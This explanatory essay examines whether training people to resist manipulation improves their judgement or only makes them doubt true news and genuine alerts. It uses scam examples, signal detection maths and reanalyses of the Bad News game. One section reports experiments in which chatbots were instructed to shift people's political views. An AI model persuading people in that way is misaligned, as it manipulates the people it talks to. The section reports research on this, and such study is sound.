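# Does training people to resist manipulation make them reject honest help and truthful AI?

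## What resistance training is and how it could backfire

Resistance training is any lesson, game, video, tip or warning that aims to make people harder to mislead. Schools, banks, governments and social media companies use it, and psychologists have studied versions of it since the 1950s. It targets manipulation, which is influence that works by hiding its aim or by getting around a person's judgement. Persuasion instead offers reasons the person can weigh. For example, a car dealer is persuading when he explains a model's crash-test results, but manipulating when he invents a rival buyer to rush the customer.

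Resistance training teaches people to spot manipulation, but it may also make them doubt honest messages, because honest and dishonest messages often look alike.

### A scam call and a real alert

Suppose a bank customer has learned to distrust any message that is urgent and frightening. On Monday, a caller claiming to be from her bank's fraud team says thieves are emptying her account and she has ten minutes to move her savings somewhere safe. She rightly hangs up. On Thursday, her real bank texts her that someone is setting up access to her account on a new phone, and asks her to get in touch at once if it isn't her. This message is also urgent and frightening, so if she follows her rule, she will ignore it and the thief will get into her account.

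Real customers hear both halves of this advice. New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman, Nicola Sladden, told customers that a genuine bank representative would never pressure anyone to act quickly, according to Scoop's *Fraud Check Delays Well Worth The Inconvenience, Says Banking Ombudsman*. In the Banking Ombudsman's *Taking a moment to read bank messages helps keep your money safe* (2026), Sladden urged customers to read and act on their banks' security alerts, because an alert is often a chance to stop a scam before any money is lost. Customers can follow both pieces of advice only if they can tell real alerts from fake ones, which scammers work hard to prevent. Bank of Ireland's *Fraud alert* (2026) describes a rise in fraudulent texts about suspicious or declined transactions, the same subjects as real alerts. AARP, the American organisation for older people, adds that these texts work partly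 by raising anxiety, which makes it harder to think clearly.

There are four ways the customer's week could go:

| | She acts on the message | She refuses or ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **Real fraud alert** | She protects her account | She misses the chance to stop a theft |
| **Scam call** | She loses money | She keeps her money |

Training can make people refuse more scams by improving their judgement or just by making them warier. Those who only become warier will also refuse more real alerts, while those with better judgement will keep answering them. Testing people only on scams can't show which happened, because they refuse more scams either way.

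Research on resistance training has concentrated on how people respond to manipulative messages. In 2020, *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* (van der Linden, Roozenbeek and Compton) still called it an open question how far one popular kind of training also helps people identify real or credible news. The closest evidence on the bank customer's problem comes from *Can you spot a scam?* (Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues, 2023), which tested responses to both scams and genuine messages. People in Kenya who were given common tips for spotting phone scams correctly identified more of the scams but fewer of the genuine messages, and their overall ability to tell the two apart did not significantly improve. The researchers interpreted this as an increase in caution.

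The customer can find out whether the text is real by ringing her bank. Bank of Ireland advises anyone who gets such a text to do this, using a number from its official website or the back of the card. But calling takes time, and many messages can't be checked this way. A reader can't ring anyone to confirm a news story or a politician's argument, and has to judge it some other way.

### Inoculation theory

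The best-known theory of resistance training comes from William McGuire, an American psychologist who compared it to vaccination. McGuire assumed that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding arguments against them. Someone who has never heard a case against brushing their teeth feels very sure that they should do it, but has no practice in defending that belief. McGuire compared this person to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who is healthy until they get their first infection.

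Inoculation has two steps. The first is a warning that someone may attack a belief the person holds, which creates what researchers call threat. Compton, van der Linden and colleagues (2021), in *Inoculation theory in the post‐truth era*, describe threat as more a motivation to protect the belief than a feeling of fear. In the second step, the person reads a weakened form of the attack, an opposing argument paired with its refutation. This gives them material for arguing back and shows them how to do it.

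*The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) reports an experiment in which 168 students at the University of Illinois read short messages about four health beliefs that almost every student accepted, such as "everyone should see his doctor at least once a year". Some messages attacked a belief and others defended it. Some defences gave reasons for the belief, while others raised two objections, such as that yearly check-ups would overload medical facilities, and refuted them in detail. The students thought they were taking a test of analytic ability. Afterwards they rated their agreement with each belief on a 15-point scale.

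Agreement averaged 12.44 without any attack and 9.94 after an attack with no defence. Among students who had read refutations of the objections used in the attack, it stayed at about 12.2, so the defence worked almost completely. When the attack used new objections, refutations alone gave no protection, and agreement fell to about 9.8. Students who had read both refutations and supporting reasons resisted new objections fairly well, averaging about 11.5. In two earlier studies, refutations alone did protect against new objections, but those studies left two days or a week between the defence and the attack. McGuire suspected that people need that time to think up support of their own.

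When students read only the supporting reasons, their agreement rose the most before any attack, but the reasons gave the least protection once the attack came. Feeling surer of a belief did not necessarily make students better able to defend it.

McGuire's design protected whatever the students already believed, whether or not it was true. Each defence opened by calling the belief obviously true. After the experiment, McGuire told the students that the messages were propaganda, written "without any necessary regard for the evidence or expert opinion". One of the four beliefs was that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year to detect tuberculosis, which doctors no longer recommend for the general public. The scoring also ignored students' reasons for keeping or changing their beliefs, so the defence counted as a failure if a student sensibly changed her mind after hearing a good objection,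 and as a success if she had simply stopped listening.

Later researchers kept much of this framework. Classic inoculation requires people to hold the desired belief already, which van der Linden and colleagues call a "healthy state", although newer "therapeutic" versions also target people who already believe something false. This seems reasonable when the protected belief is well supported, as with the scientific consensus on climate change. But the designer has to choose the right belief, because the method includes no way to identify it. A tobacco company could use the same two steps to shield smokers from health warnings.

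### From single claims to general techniques

Early inoculation dealt with one belief at a time. A more recent example concerns an online petition which claims that more than 31,000 scientists see no evidence of human-caused global warming. In a 2017 experiment with 2,167 people, described by Compton and colleagues, researchers warned some participants about the petition before showing it to them. They explained that some signatures were fake (the list included members of the Spice Girls), that 31,000 people is about 0.3% of US science graduates, and that many signatories had no expertise in climate science. These participants kept an accurate view of the scientific consensus after seeing the petition. A brief warning without the details also helped, but less than half as much.

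This works, but each new falsehood needs a new refutation. In the same year, a team led by the climate communication researcher John Cook tried a broader approach, explaining the trick of using fake experts without mentioning the petition. People who had read the explanation were still less affected by the petition when they saw it later. Other researchers have since built training around manipulation techniques like this one, including the browser game *Bad News*, in which players act as a fake-news producer.

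According to the 2023 review *Countering Misinformation*, teaching people to recognize a manipulation technique helps with many more messages than refuting a specific claim, but refutation may work better when the trainer knows which claim people are about to encounter.

The switch to techniques also changes how training could go wrong. A mistaken refutation of one claim mostly affects what people believe about that claim, but people who learn to spot a technique apply the lesson to every message they read, and honest people use many of the same techniques. Inoculation researchers teach emotional language as a warning sign, for example, but it also appears in hurricane warnings, charity appeals and fraud alerts. How much a warning sign should count depends on how much more often it appears in dishonest messages than in honest ones, and people can't learn that from a lesson that shows only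 dishonest examples. Kubilay and colleagues found suggestive evidence of this problem in their scam experiment, where participants were more likely to misjudge a genuine message if it contained scam-like features.

According to *Countering Misinformation*, this side effect is fairly common. Some fake-news games, media-literacy tips and warning labels have lowered people's trust in real news along with their belief in false news. Obviously true items seem to be unaffected. If that is right, the true messages that lose trust are the ones that look a bit doubtful, such as the bank's text about a new phone.

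Inoculation is only one method, and people often confuse it with three others:

- **Inoculation**, or prebunking, warns people of an attempt to mislead them and shows them a weakened, refuted example before they meet the real thing.
- **Media-literacy tips** teach habits for judging information, such as looking up what other websites report about a source.
- **General warnings** tell people that they may meet misleading content, without refuting an example of it.
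- **Accuracy prompts** briefly remind people to consider whether a claim is true, and teach no new skill.

### The persuasion knowledge model

Inoculation theory explains how people defend a belief. A theory from consumer research deals with how people respond when they notice someone trying to influence them. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) proposed that people learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and draw on this knowledge to cope with persuasion attempts.

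The important step in the model is that recognising something as a tactic changes what it means to a person. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) gives the example of advertisers who use babies and puppies to appeal to emotions. A viewer who recognises the puppy as a sales tactic may resist the advertisement. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater, 2024) describes a restaurant listing with no hygiene grade. One customer assumes the missing grade is a glitch, but another who knows why businesses leave things out may conclude that the restaurant has something to hide.

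This step does not check whether the message is true. The viewer has learned what the advertiser is trying to do, but the car in the advertisement may still be safe. Fransen and colleagues note that a person can dismiss a source because of a single cue, while arguing against the content takes more effort. They also cite research suggesting that people may generalise from one bad experience to a belief such as "all advertising is untruthful". Such a belief is an example of blanket skepticism, in which people disbelieve more without getting better at telling true from false.

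In Friestad and Wright's model, people can recognise a tactic and still trust it. Gurney and colleagues explain that a customer may be open to a business that seems to be helping with the customer's own goals, and skeptical of one that seems to put its own goals first. *Beyond Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2017) showed in four studies that thinking about persuasion can make people rate a seller more favourably when the seller's tactic is credible. A meta-analysis, *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), found that most results link persuasion knowledge to less favourable evaluations, though the findings vary considerably.

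Many studies of persuasion prompt people to think only about its suspicious side, which may explain some of the skepticism they find. *Priming Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2020) compared these one-sided prompts with balanced ones that covered both good and bad motives, in three experiments with more than 2,500 participants. The two kinds of prompt could affect skepticism differently. This matters for training because a scam lesson that covers only tricks is one-sided in the same way. Even a balanced lesson about motives would be incomplete, because a speaker's motives don't determine whether a claim is true.

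### Why AI raises the stakes

Conversational AI makes both kinds of mistake more serious. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, cite several experiments from 2025 on how AI conversations can shift people's views on political issues and candidates. Their own two studies used chatbots instructed to change participants' minds about topics such as housing policy. People who received no warning moved about 8 points toward the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale, after conversations that could be as short as three exchanges. That estimate is rough because it compares the same people before and after the conversation and has wide uncertainty.

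The same ability to change minds can also do good. Orchinik and Rand point to AI dialogues that debunk conspiracy theories, and to a 2026 article on using conversational AI to reduce skepticism about science. A user who learns to resist all persuasion by chatbots would lose these benefits.

There is already some sign of this problem. Orchinik and Rand report that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by talking to it, citing one earlier paper on persuading voters and another on correcting conspiracy beliefs. So the distrust that protects a person from a political chatbot also seems to make an accurate correction less likely to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand therefore call for research on how to reduce the influence of manipulative AI while keeping the benefits of accurate AI, so that people become more discerning and not just more skeptical.

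## How to tell better judgement from general doubt, and what each error costs

Psychologists use signal detection theory to find out whether a lesson has improved people's judgement or only made them warier. The theory is a mathematical account of how people make yes-or-no decisions from uncertain evidence, and Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, traces it to studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who saw a faint blip had to decide whether it was a plane or static. The more faint blips he reported, the fewer planes he missed, but the more false alarms he raised. He could therefore catch more planes without getting any better at telling them from static, so the number he caught could not show how good he was at the job.

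### The evidence scale and the criterion

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, use the theory to re-examine studies of fake-news games. The theory assumes that each news item leaves the reader with an impression of how true it is, on a scale from "seems false" to "seems true". True items seem truer than false ones on average, but impressions vary. A true story may seem doubtful because the reader has never heard of the newspaper, and a false one may seem true because it resembles something she remembers.

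Her impressions of true items form a bell curve on the scale, and her impressions of false items form another further to the left. Where the curves overlap, a true item and a false item can look exactly alike to her.

She therefore needs a cut-off, called a criterion. She calls everything above it true and everything below it false. Training can push the two curves further apart, so that she confuses fewer items. It can also lead her to raise the criterion, so that she demands more evidence before she believes anything.

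Philip Higham, a psychologist at the University of Southampton, gives an example from his own career. He had taught in Canada, where an average undergraduate essay earned about 70%. When he moved to Britain, he marked his first batch of essays by the same standard, then found that 70% is a first-class mark there. He re-marked the batch, aiming for an average of about 62%. His opinion of each essay had not changed, and he had only raised the standard an essay had to meet for each mark.

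### Putting numbers on discernment and bias

The calculation starts from two percentages. The hit rate, H, is the share of true items that a person calls true. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false items that she calls true. (Stafford and some other writers code these the other way round, so that spotting a falsehood counts as a hit.)

The next step converts each percentage into a distance along a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Statisticians write this conversion as z. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Two formulas then give discernment and response bias:

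d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The first number, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves. It is 0 for someone who can only guess, and higher for someone who is better at telling true from false. The second number, c, is the distance from the criterion to the point midway between the curves. It is positive if the person leans towards disbelief and negative if they lean towards belief. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives formulas for these and related measures.

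Suppose that before a lesson people believe 80% of true messages and 40% of false ones. Since z(80%) is 0.84 and z(40%) is −0.25, d′ is about 1.09 and c is about −0.29, slightly on the trusting side. Suppose the lesson then raises their criterion by 0.5 without making them any better at telling the messages apart. They will believe only about 63% of true messages and about 23% of false ones. The fall in false beliefs looks like a clear improvement on its own, but d′ is still 1.09. The table compares this with a lesson that produces the same fall in false beliefs through better judgement.

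| | True messages believed (H) | False messages believed (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the lesson** | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| **After, if people are only warier** | 63% | 23% | 1.09 | 0.21 |
| **After, if people judge better** | 80% | 23% | 1.59 | −0.04 |

Researchers who tested people only on false messages would see belief fall from 40% to 23% in both cases and report the same success. Some published studies have this design. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) describes a test of short YouTube videos about manipulation techniques. Viewers became better at naming the technique in a manipulative statement, but the test contained no honest statements, so it could not show whether they had also begun to see manipulation where there was none. The Kenyan phone-scam experiment by Kubilay and colleagues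 included genuine messages, and its results resemble the "only warier" row.

In the bottom row of the table, c rises from −0.29 to −0.04 even though people believe as many true messages as before. The measure c compares the criterion with the midpoint between the curves. If false messages start to look more false, their curve moves left and the midpoint moves with it, so c rises even if the criterion stays where it was. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham warn that a change in measured bias does not prove that anyone has moved their criterion. So to show blanket skepticism, researchers need to see that c has risen, d′ has stayed flat, and people believe fewer true messages.

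### ROC curves

Calculating d′ from one pair of percentages requires assuming that the two bell curves are equally wide. If they aren't, d′ can change when only the criterion has moved. Researchers can avoid the assumption by asking for ratings instead of yes-or-no answers.

A seven-point scale from "unreliable" to "reliable" works like six yes-or-no tests at once. The researcher first counts only a 7 as "true", then counts a 6 or 7, then a 5, 6 or 7, and so on, and works out H and F each time. Higham and colleagues do this for an imaginary group whose curves lie one standard deviation apart:

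| Ratings counted as "true" | H | F |
|---|---|---|
| 7 only | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 6 or more | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 5 or more | 50.0% | 15.9% |
| 4 or more | 84.1% | 50.0% |
| 3 or more | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 2 or more | 99.9% | 97.7% |

Plotting H against F for every row gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. People who guess produce a straight diagonal line, because they believe true and false items equally often. The better people are at telling the two apart, the further the curve bows above that line. If they only become warier, their points move down the same curve towards the bottom left corner, where they believe few items of either kind.

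The area under the curve, or AUC, sums this up in one number. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discernment, and equals the chance that a randomly chosen true item seems truer than a randomly chosen false one. Researchers usually estimate it by joining the points with straight lines, which slightly understates the area. For the group in the table, straight lines give about 0.74 and the smooth curve gives 0.76. For the people in the earlier example, the smooth curve gives 0.78 both before and after they became warier.

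### Why the gap between true and false ratings can mislead

Many researchers use a simpler measure called discernment, which is the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) recommends it in place of tests that use only false items.

They argue mostly against tests that use only false items. These tests don't measure whether people believe true things, but refusing to believe a true report that a vaccine works can amount to a false belief about the vaccine. True content is also far more common than false content on social media, so a lesson that breeds general doubt will do most of its damage by making people doubt true content. Some disinformation campaigns may also aim to create this doubt, in which case a programme that spread it would be helping them.

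Guay and colleagues also recommend looking at true and false items separately, because two programmes can widen the gap between belief in true and false items by the same amount in opposite ways. One might make people believe everything more, especially the truths, while the other makes them believe everything less, especially the falsehoods. They add that using the simple gap assumes believing one falsehood is exactly as bad as believing one truth is good. Researchers who disagree with that weighting should choose another and write it down before they run the experiment.

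Higham and colleagues agree that every test needs true items, but they object to subtracting F from H because the gap changes with the criterion even when discernment stays the same. In the earlier example the gap only goes from 40 points to 41, because the criterion started a little below the midpoint and ended about as far above it. The change is larger for people with the same d′ of 1.09 who start out very trusting, with c at −1. They believe 94% of true items and 67% of false ones, a gap of 26 points. If they raise their criterion to 0, they believe 71% and 29%, and the gap grows to 42 points. A researcher would conclude that their discernment had greatly improved, although it had not changed. If they then raised c to 1, the gap would shrink back to 26 points and their discernment would seem to have fallen just as much.

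Differences in how people use rating scales can also distort results. Higham and colleagues modelled three groups with identical discernment who rated news from 1 to 7. The gap between ratings of true and false news was 1.00 in a group that spread its ratings across the scale, 1.18 in a more skeptical group, and 2.18 in a group that gave mostly 1s and 7s. The AUC varied by only 0.019 across the three groups.

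Higham and colleagues also found a published case, an experiment in which about 1,200 players of the fake-news game *Bad News* rated nine social media posts before and after playing. Ratings of both true and fake posts fell, but ratings of fake posts fell further, so the original researchers concluded that the game had improved discernment. In the reanalysis, the average AUC was 0.82 before the game and 0.83 after it, which was not a statistically significant difference. Response bias moved clearly towards disbelief, from 0.11 to 0.25 on an index from −1 to 1. However, seven of the nine posts were fake, so each player's AUC depends heavily on two true posts, and players who noticed how many posts were fake had some reason to become suspicious.

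Higham and colleagues have the better argument about what counts as discernment. But a wider gap does mean that people would make fewer mistakes on a test with equal numbers of true and false items. The very trusting people above would go from 63% correct to 71% on such a test. Researchers go wrong when they apply that result to ordinary life. If only 5% of the items people met were false, the same change would take this group from 91% correct to 71%.

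Researchers can't tell from the AUC whether a programme is worth having either, because the AUC leaves out where people put their criterion, and a programme can do a lot of good or harm just by moving it. They need H and F, and they also need to know from outside the experiment how common false messages are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### What each error costs

If the people in the earlier example, who believed 80% of true messages and 40% of false ones, receive 1,000 messages of which 5% are false, they see 950 true messages and 50 false ones. Before the lesson, they believe 760 of the true messages and 20 of the false ones. After the lesson makes them warier, they believe about 602 true messages and 11 false ones. The lesson prevents about 9 false beliefs but also loses about 158 true ones, so a false belief would have to do about 18 times as much harm as a missed truth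 to justify it. A lesson that improved their judgement, as in the last row of the first table, would prevent the same 9 false beliefs and lose no true ones.

The answer depends heavily on the base rate, the share of messages that are false:

| Share of messages that are false | False beliefs prevented per 1,000 messages | True beliefs lost | How many times worse a false belief must be |
|---|---|---|---|
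| 1% | 2 | 165 | 94 |
| 5% | 9 | 158 | 18 |
| 20% | 35 | 133 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 87 | 83 | 0.95 |

There is also a general formula for the best place to put the criterion. Let p be the share of messages that are false, B the cost of believing a false message and M the cost of rejecting a true one. If the two bell curves are equally wide, then:

best c = ln[ pB / ((1 − p)M) ] / d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which is 0 when the number in brackets is 1, positive when it is larger and negative when it is smaller. People should lean towards disbelief when pB is larger than (1 − p)M, that is, when falsehoods would do more total damage than missed truths. Otherwise they should lean towards belief.

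If 5% of messages are false, both kinds of error are equally harmful and d′ is 1.09, the best c is about −2.7. Someone with that criterion believes almost everything, including 98% of the false messages. When 19 messages in 20 are true, even one that looks rather doubtful is probably true, and a person with this d′ can't pick out the false ones well enough to gain by trying. If training doubled their d′, the best c would be about −1.3, and it would be worth doubting some messages they should previously have accepted. They could then reject about 40% of the false messages while rejecting fewer than 1% of the true ones.

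The two errors rarely do equal harm, and sometimes rejecting a truth does more harm than believing a falsehood. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham give an example from the pandemic. People who rejected the evidence for COVID-19 vaccines might refuse vaccination and endanger themselves and others. People who believed that 5G masts cause COVID-19 might vandalise a mast, which would do much less harm.

If someone gets a call asking her to move her savings, she may lose everything by believing a scammer, but if she doubts a genuine caller she only has to ring the bank back. Suppose the first mistake is 100 times as bad as the second. Then even if only 5% of such calls are scams, the best c is about 1.5, and she should turn away more than 80% of the genuine callers and ring them back. "Never move money because a caller tells you to" is therefore a good rule, although it doesn't improve her discernment.

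The same reasoning doesn't apply to the bank's text about a new phone, because ignoring a real alert can harm her as much as falling for a fake one. How suspicious she should be therefore depends on how many such texts are fake. Ringing the bank helps here too, because it lets her doubt the text without missing a real alert. If she just deletes the text and it was real, she risks the full harm of ignoring it.

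The same problem arises in medicine and biology. In *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) give the example of a doctor who must decide from ambiguous signs whether to recommend a biopsy. They complain that researchers tend to study either the unclear evidence or the uncertain payoffs, when real decisions like this one involve both. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse argues for high suspicion with his "smoke detector principle". *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* retells his example of an impala that hears a noise behind a bush, too loud for a mouse but not clearly a lion. Running away uses some energy and interrupts the impala's meal, but staying could get it killed, so it should run even if many such noises turn out to be harmless.

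The impala's reasoning works because the animal loses little by running. The same reasoning would serve a news reader poorly, because she loses something each time she dismisses a true story.

### Do people already doubt too much?

If people tend to be gullible, making them more suspicious might do some good even if they get no better at telling true from false. But the largest review of the evidence, *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), suggests that people are already slightly too suspicious of news. It combined results from 67 articles in which 194,438 people in 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news, and it included only people who had received no training or other treatment.

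People were good at telling true news from false, rating true news higher by 1.12 standard deviations on average, which is a large difference. Their errors leaned slightly towards skepticism. On a scale from 0 to 1, true news averaged about 0.60 when it should have scored 1, an error of 0.40, while false news averaged 0.36 when it should have scored 0. Across all the studies, the error on true news was larger by 0.32 standard deviations, and about 59% of the individuals whose ratings could be examined showed this bias.

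The bias also depended on politics. People were no worse at telling true from false when a story went against their own side, but they rated both true and false stories of this kind as less accurate. For stories that suited their side, the review found no significant bias in either direction. Teaching general suspicion could therefore worsen the bias if people apply it mainly to news they dislike.

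Most of the articles didn't supply individual ratings, so Pfänder and Altay measured discernment by subtracting averages, the method that Higham and colleagues criticise. For the 22 articles that did, covering about 42,000 people, they recalculated the results with d′ and c and reached the same main conclusions.

A more serious worry is that most of the studies took their false stories from fact-checking websites, and a story that fact-checkers bother to debunk may be easier to doubt than the average falsehood. Three American papers instead used headlines collected automatically as news outlets published them, which fact-checkers or researchers judged soon afterwards. In those studies, people were worse at telling true from false and leaned towards believing too much. This weakens the claim that people are too skeptical in general. The safer conclusion is that people often doubt true news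 when choosing between mainstream reports and well-known fakes, which is also the choice that most tests of resistance training give them.

*Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022) makes a stronger argument, which relies on unreliable news being rare and would hold even if people were fairly gullible. In its simple model, 5% of news comes from unreliable sources, and people accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of unreliable news. The model's score is the share of all news that people rightly accept minus the share they wrongly accept. The paper compares a perfect defence against misinformation, which cuts its acceptance from 30% to zero, with a small rise in the acceptance of reliable news.

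In their simulations, the perfect defence, which ends all belief in misinformation, did about as much good as raising the acceptance of reliable news from 60% to 61%. The model's own averages give a slightly higher figure. Misinformation makes up 5% of news and people accept 30% of it, so the perfect defence gains 1.5 points. Each extra percentage point of trust in reliable news gains 0.95, so it takes a rise of about 1.6 points to match the perfect defence. That is still a small rise, and even if people accepted 90% of misinformation, a rise of about 5 points would be enough.

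The paper doesn't call for abandoning the fight against misinformation, and it accepts that misinformation may be rare partly because of that fight. It argues that extra effort would achieve more if it went into trust in reliable sources. But its model compares hypothetical improvements and leaves out how hard each would be to achieve. The paper calls raising trust in good sources "a daunting task" and cites only preliminary evidence that it can be done, such as experiments in which people trusted a story more when a box explained who had reported it and how.

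One objection is that the model gives every item equal weight, while a few falsehoods do enormous harm. Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2023) stress in *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* that misinformation can harm individuals and societies, including through people's health behaviour. Acerbi and colleagues anticipated this objection. They answer that reliable information could counter every damaging falsehood, and that accepting the correction would do as much good as accepting the falsehood does harm. They also cite evidence that much misinformation has little effect on what people do.

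The case for raising trust is stronger for news than for requests for money. Raising trust works against a vaccine rumour when people also see the correction. It works less well against fraud. If a customer loses her savings to one caller, believing 19 routine messages from her bank doesn't make up for the loss, because most true messages have little at stake.

Another reply concerns the 5% figure. Acerbi and colleagues took it from studies in the United States and Europe, where estimates range from 0.1% of people's online news in the United Kingdom to 6% in the highest American study. Most of these studies count stories from websites known for unreliable news, and leave out personal posts, group chats and memes. The figure also depends on how misinformation is defined, and would be higher if the definition covered any false information. In an article published by the Pulitzer Center, the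 researcher Jon Roozenbeek says that people don't see much misinformation if it means only fabricated news, which made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet in one study reported there. Researchers still disagree about how widespread the problem is, and Mercier and the inoculation researcher Sander van der Linden argued about it in Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024).

Much less is known about the rest of the world. *Towards the study of world misinformation* (2025) warns that research relies heavily on online studies from a few wealthy nations, and names a fishermen's WhatsApp group and a refugee camp among the places that need study. If a fifth of the messages in such a group were false, the warier criterion from the earlier example would be the better choice once believing a false message did about 4 times as much harm as rejecting a true one, rather than 18 times.

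Base rates also differ between people in the same country. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues found in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that exposure to false and inflammatory content is generally low but concentrated in a narrow fringe strongly motivated to seek it out. Those people might benefit from being more suspicious of their usual sources, but they are probably the least likely to sit through a lesson on resisting manipulation. A lesson for the general public will mostly reach people who see few falsehoods and have the most to lose from doubting everything a little more.

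## Games and videos that teach manipulation techniques

Researchers disagree about whether teaching people about manipulation techniques improves their discernment or only makes them more doubtful. They mostly argue about *Bad News*, a browser game in which players act as a fake-news producer. More than a million people have played it, and it is available in over 20 languages.

### How the game and the videos work

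A *Bad News* player tries to win social media followers while staying credible. The game shows posts that look like tweets and asks the player what to do next. It rewards misleading choices and steers players back towards them when they choose something else. Players earn a badge for each of six techniques, which Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, list under the acronym DEPICT:

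- **D**iscrediting opponents, for example by calling a fact-checker corrupt instead of answering the correction
- **E**motional language, which frightens or angers readers
- **P**olarization, which drives two groups further apart
- **I**mpersonation of people through fake accounts
- **C**onspiracy theories
- **T**rolling, which provokes outrage

The player's own misleading posts are the weakened dose in the inoculation analogy. The designers wanted the game to be a "broad-spectrum vaccine", meaning that someone who had used a technique in it would later recognise that technique in posts on any subject. A related game, *Go Viral!*, deals with misinformation about COVID-19.

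Videos teach similar lessons without requiring people to take part. In Context's *Prebunking how to build resilience against online misinformation*, the designers of five short videos name the technique each one covers: emotionally manipulative language, false dichotomies (presenting two options as the only ones), incoherence (arguments that contradict each other), ad hominem attacks (criticising a person instead of their argument) and scapegoating.

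Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues tested such videos in a 2022 paper that included a trial on YouTube. Viewers in the trial became better at naming the techniques, but they weren't tested on honest statements, so the trial can't show whether they also came to distrust honest messages.

### The first tests of *Bad News*

In the first evaluation of the game, published in 2019, about 14,000 online players rated the reliability of some headlines, played the game, and rated the same headlines again. They trusted the fake ones less the second time. But the study had no control group, so people might have become more suspicious simply from seeing the headlines twice.

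Basol and colleagues added a control group in 2020. Just under 200 people rated the reliability of 21 tweets from 1 to 7, played either *Bad News* or Tetris, and then rated the same tweets again. Ratings of false tweets fell further among the *Bad News* players, by 0.60 standard deviations (Cohen's d, not to be confused with d′, the measure of discernment). Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Basol and colleagues concluded that the game made people better at spotting misinformation techniques.

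However, 18 of the 21 tweets were false and only three were true, and the main result came from the false ones. Players would have produced the same result if they had just become more suspicious of everything.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed data from five earlier studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, using ROC curves to measure discernment and response bias separately. They concluded that when the true and fake items were comparable, the games didn't improve discernment. Instead, players answered "false" more often to both kinds of item.

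Seabrooke and colleagues later collected the ROC results for *Bad News*, including those from two experiments by Maertens and colleagues, two papers by Roozenbeek and colleagues, and a study in India by Iyengar and colleagues. The table shows how much people changed after playing, in Cohen's d. Bold figures are statistically significant, and a positive number in the last column means more "false" answers.

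| Test of *Bad News* | People in the experiment | Change in discernment | Shift towards "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluation, 2019 | about 14,000 | **0.17** | **0.40** |
| Basol, 2020 | 198 | 0.09 | **0.47** |
| Maertens, 2021, first experiment | 118 | 0.12 | **1.40** |
| Maertens, 2021, second experiment | 110 | 0.20 | **0.87** |
| Roozenbeek, 2021, headline set A | 480 across both sets | 0.16 | **0.39** |
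| Roozenbeek, 2021, headline set B | | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Roozenbeek, 2022, first experiment | 1,216 | 0.02 | **0.37** |
| Roozenbeek, 2022, second experiment, set A | 968 across both sets | **0.13** | **0.19** |
| Roozenbeek, 2022, second experiment, set B | | 0.05 | −0.08 |
| Iyengar, 2023 | 1,002 | **0.45** | **0.15** |

In most rows of the table, the shift towards "false" is larger than the gain in discernment. But the game may not have caused all of that shift. In the first Maertens experiment, the control group also became more skeptical, by 0.55, so rating the same posts twice can make people warier even without the game. The larger experiments had no control group to measure this effect.

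The changes in discernment are all positive, though most are too small to be statistically significant. That would be a little surprising if the game had no effect on discernment, but flaws in some of these experiments could produce a gain by themselves.

The 2019 evaluation is an example of what researchers call a ceiling effect. Its researchers had made up the fake headlines, so readers couldn't be sure about them. The true headlines had been widely reported, and people rated them near the top of the scale before playing. General suspicion would lower ratings of the fake headlines but barely change ratings of stories that everyone already knew were true. The gap would widen, and an ROC analysis would show better discernment, even if players had learned only to be more suspicious.

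### Four student replications

The clearest independent test came from undergraduates at the University of Victoria in Canada. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four teams of psychology students each ran their own version of the Basol experiment, with tweets updated for Canadian readers. Most importantly, they used eight true tweets instead of three, alongside 24 false ones, and planned from the start to analyse both. In total, 180 people played *Bad News* and 173 played Tetris.

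All four teams reproduced the original finding. *Bad News* players lowered their belief in false tweets more than Tetris players did, by between 0.56 and 1.23. But they also lost belief in true tweets. The next table gives the fall in belief among *Bad News* players from before the game to after it:

| Team | False tweets | True tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Bad News Bears | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Fake News Dudes | 0.62 | 0.56 |
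| pHackers | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Bikes | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| All four teams | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Only the Bikes team found a significantly larger effect on false tweets, and that result was barely significant (p = 0.04). Across the four teams, playing *Bad News* made no detectable difference to AUC, the measure of discernment that doesn't depend on how suspicious people are, but it clearly shifted response bias towards "false". The data were about eight times as likely if the game had no effect on discernment as if it had one.

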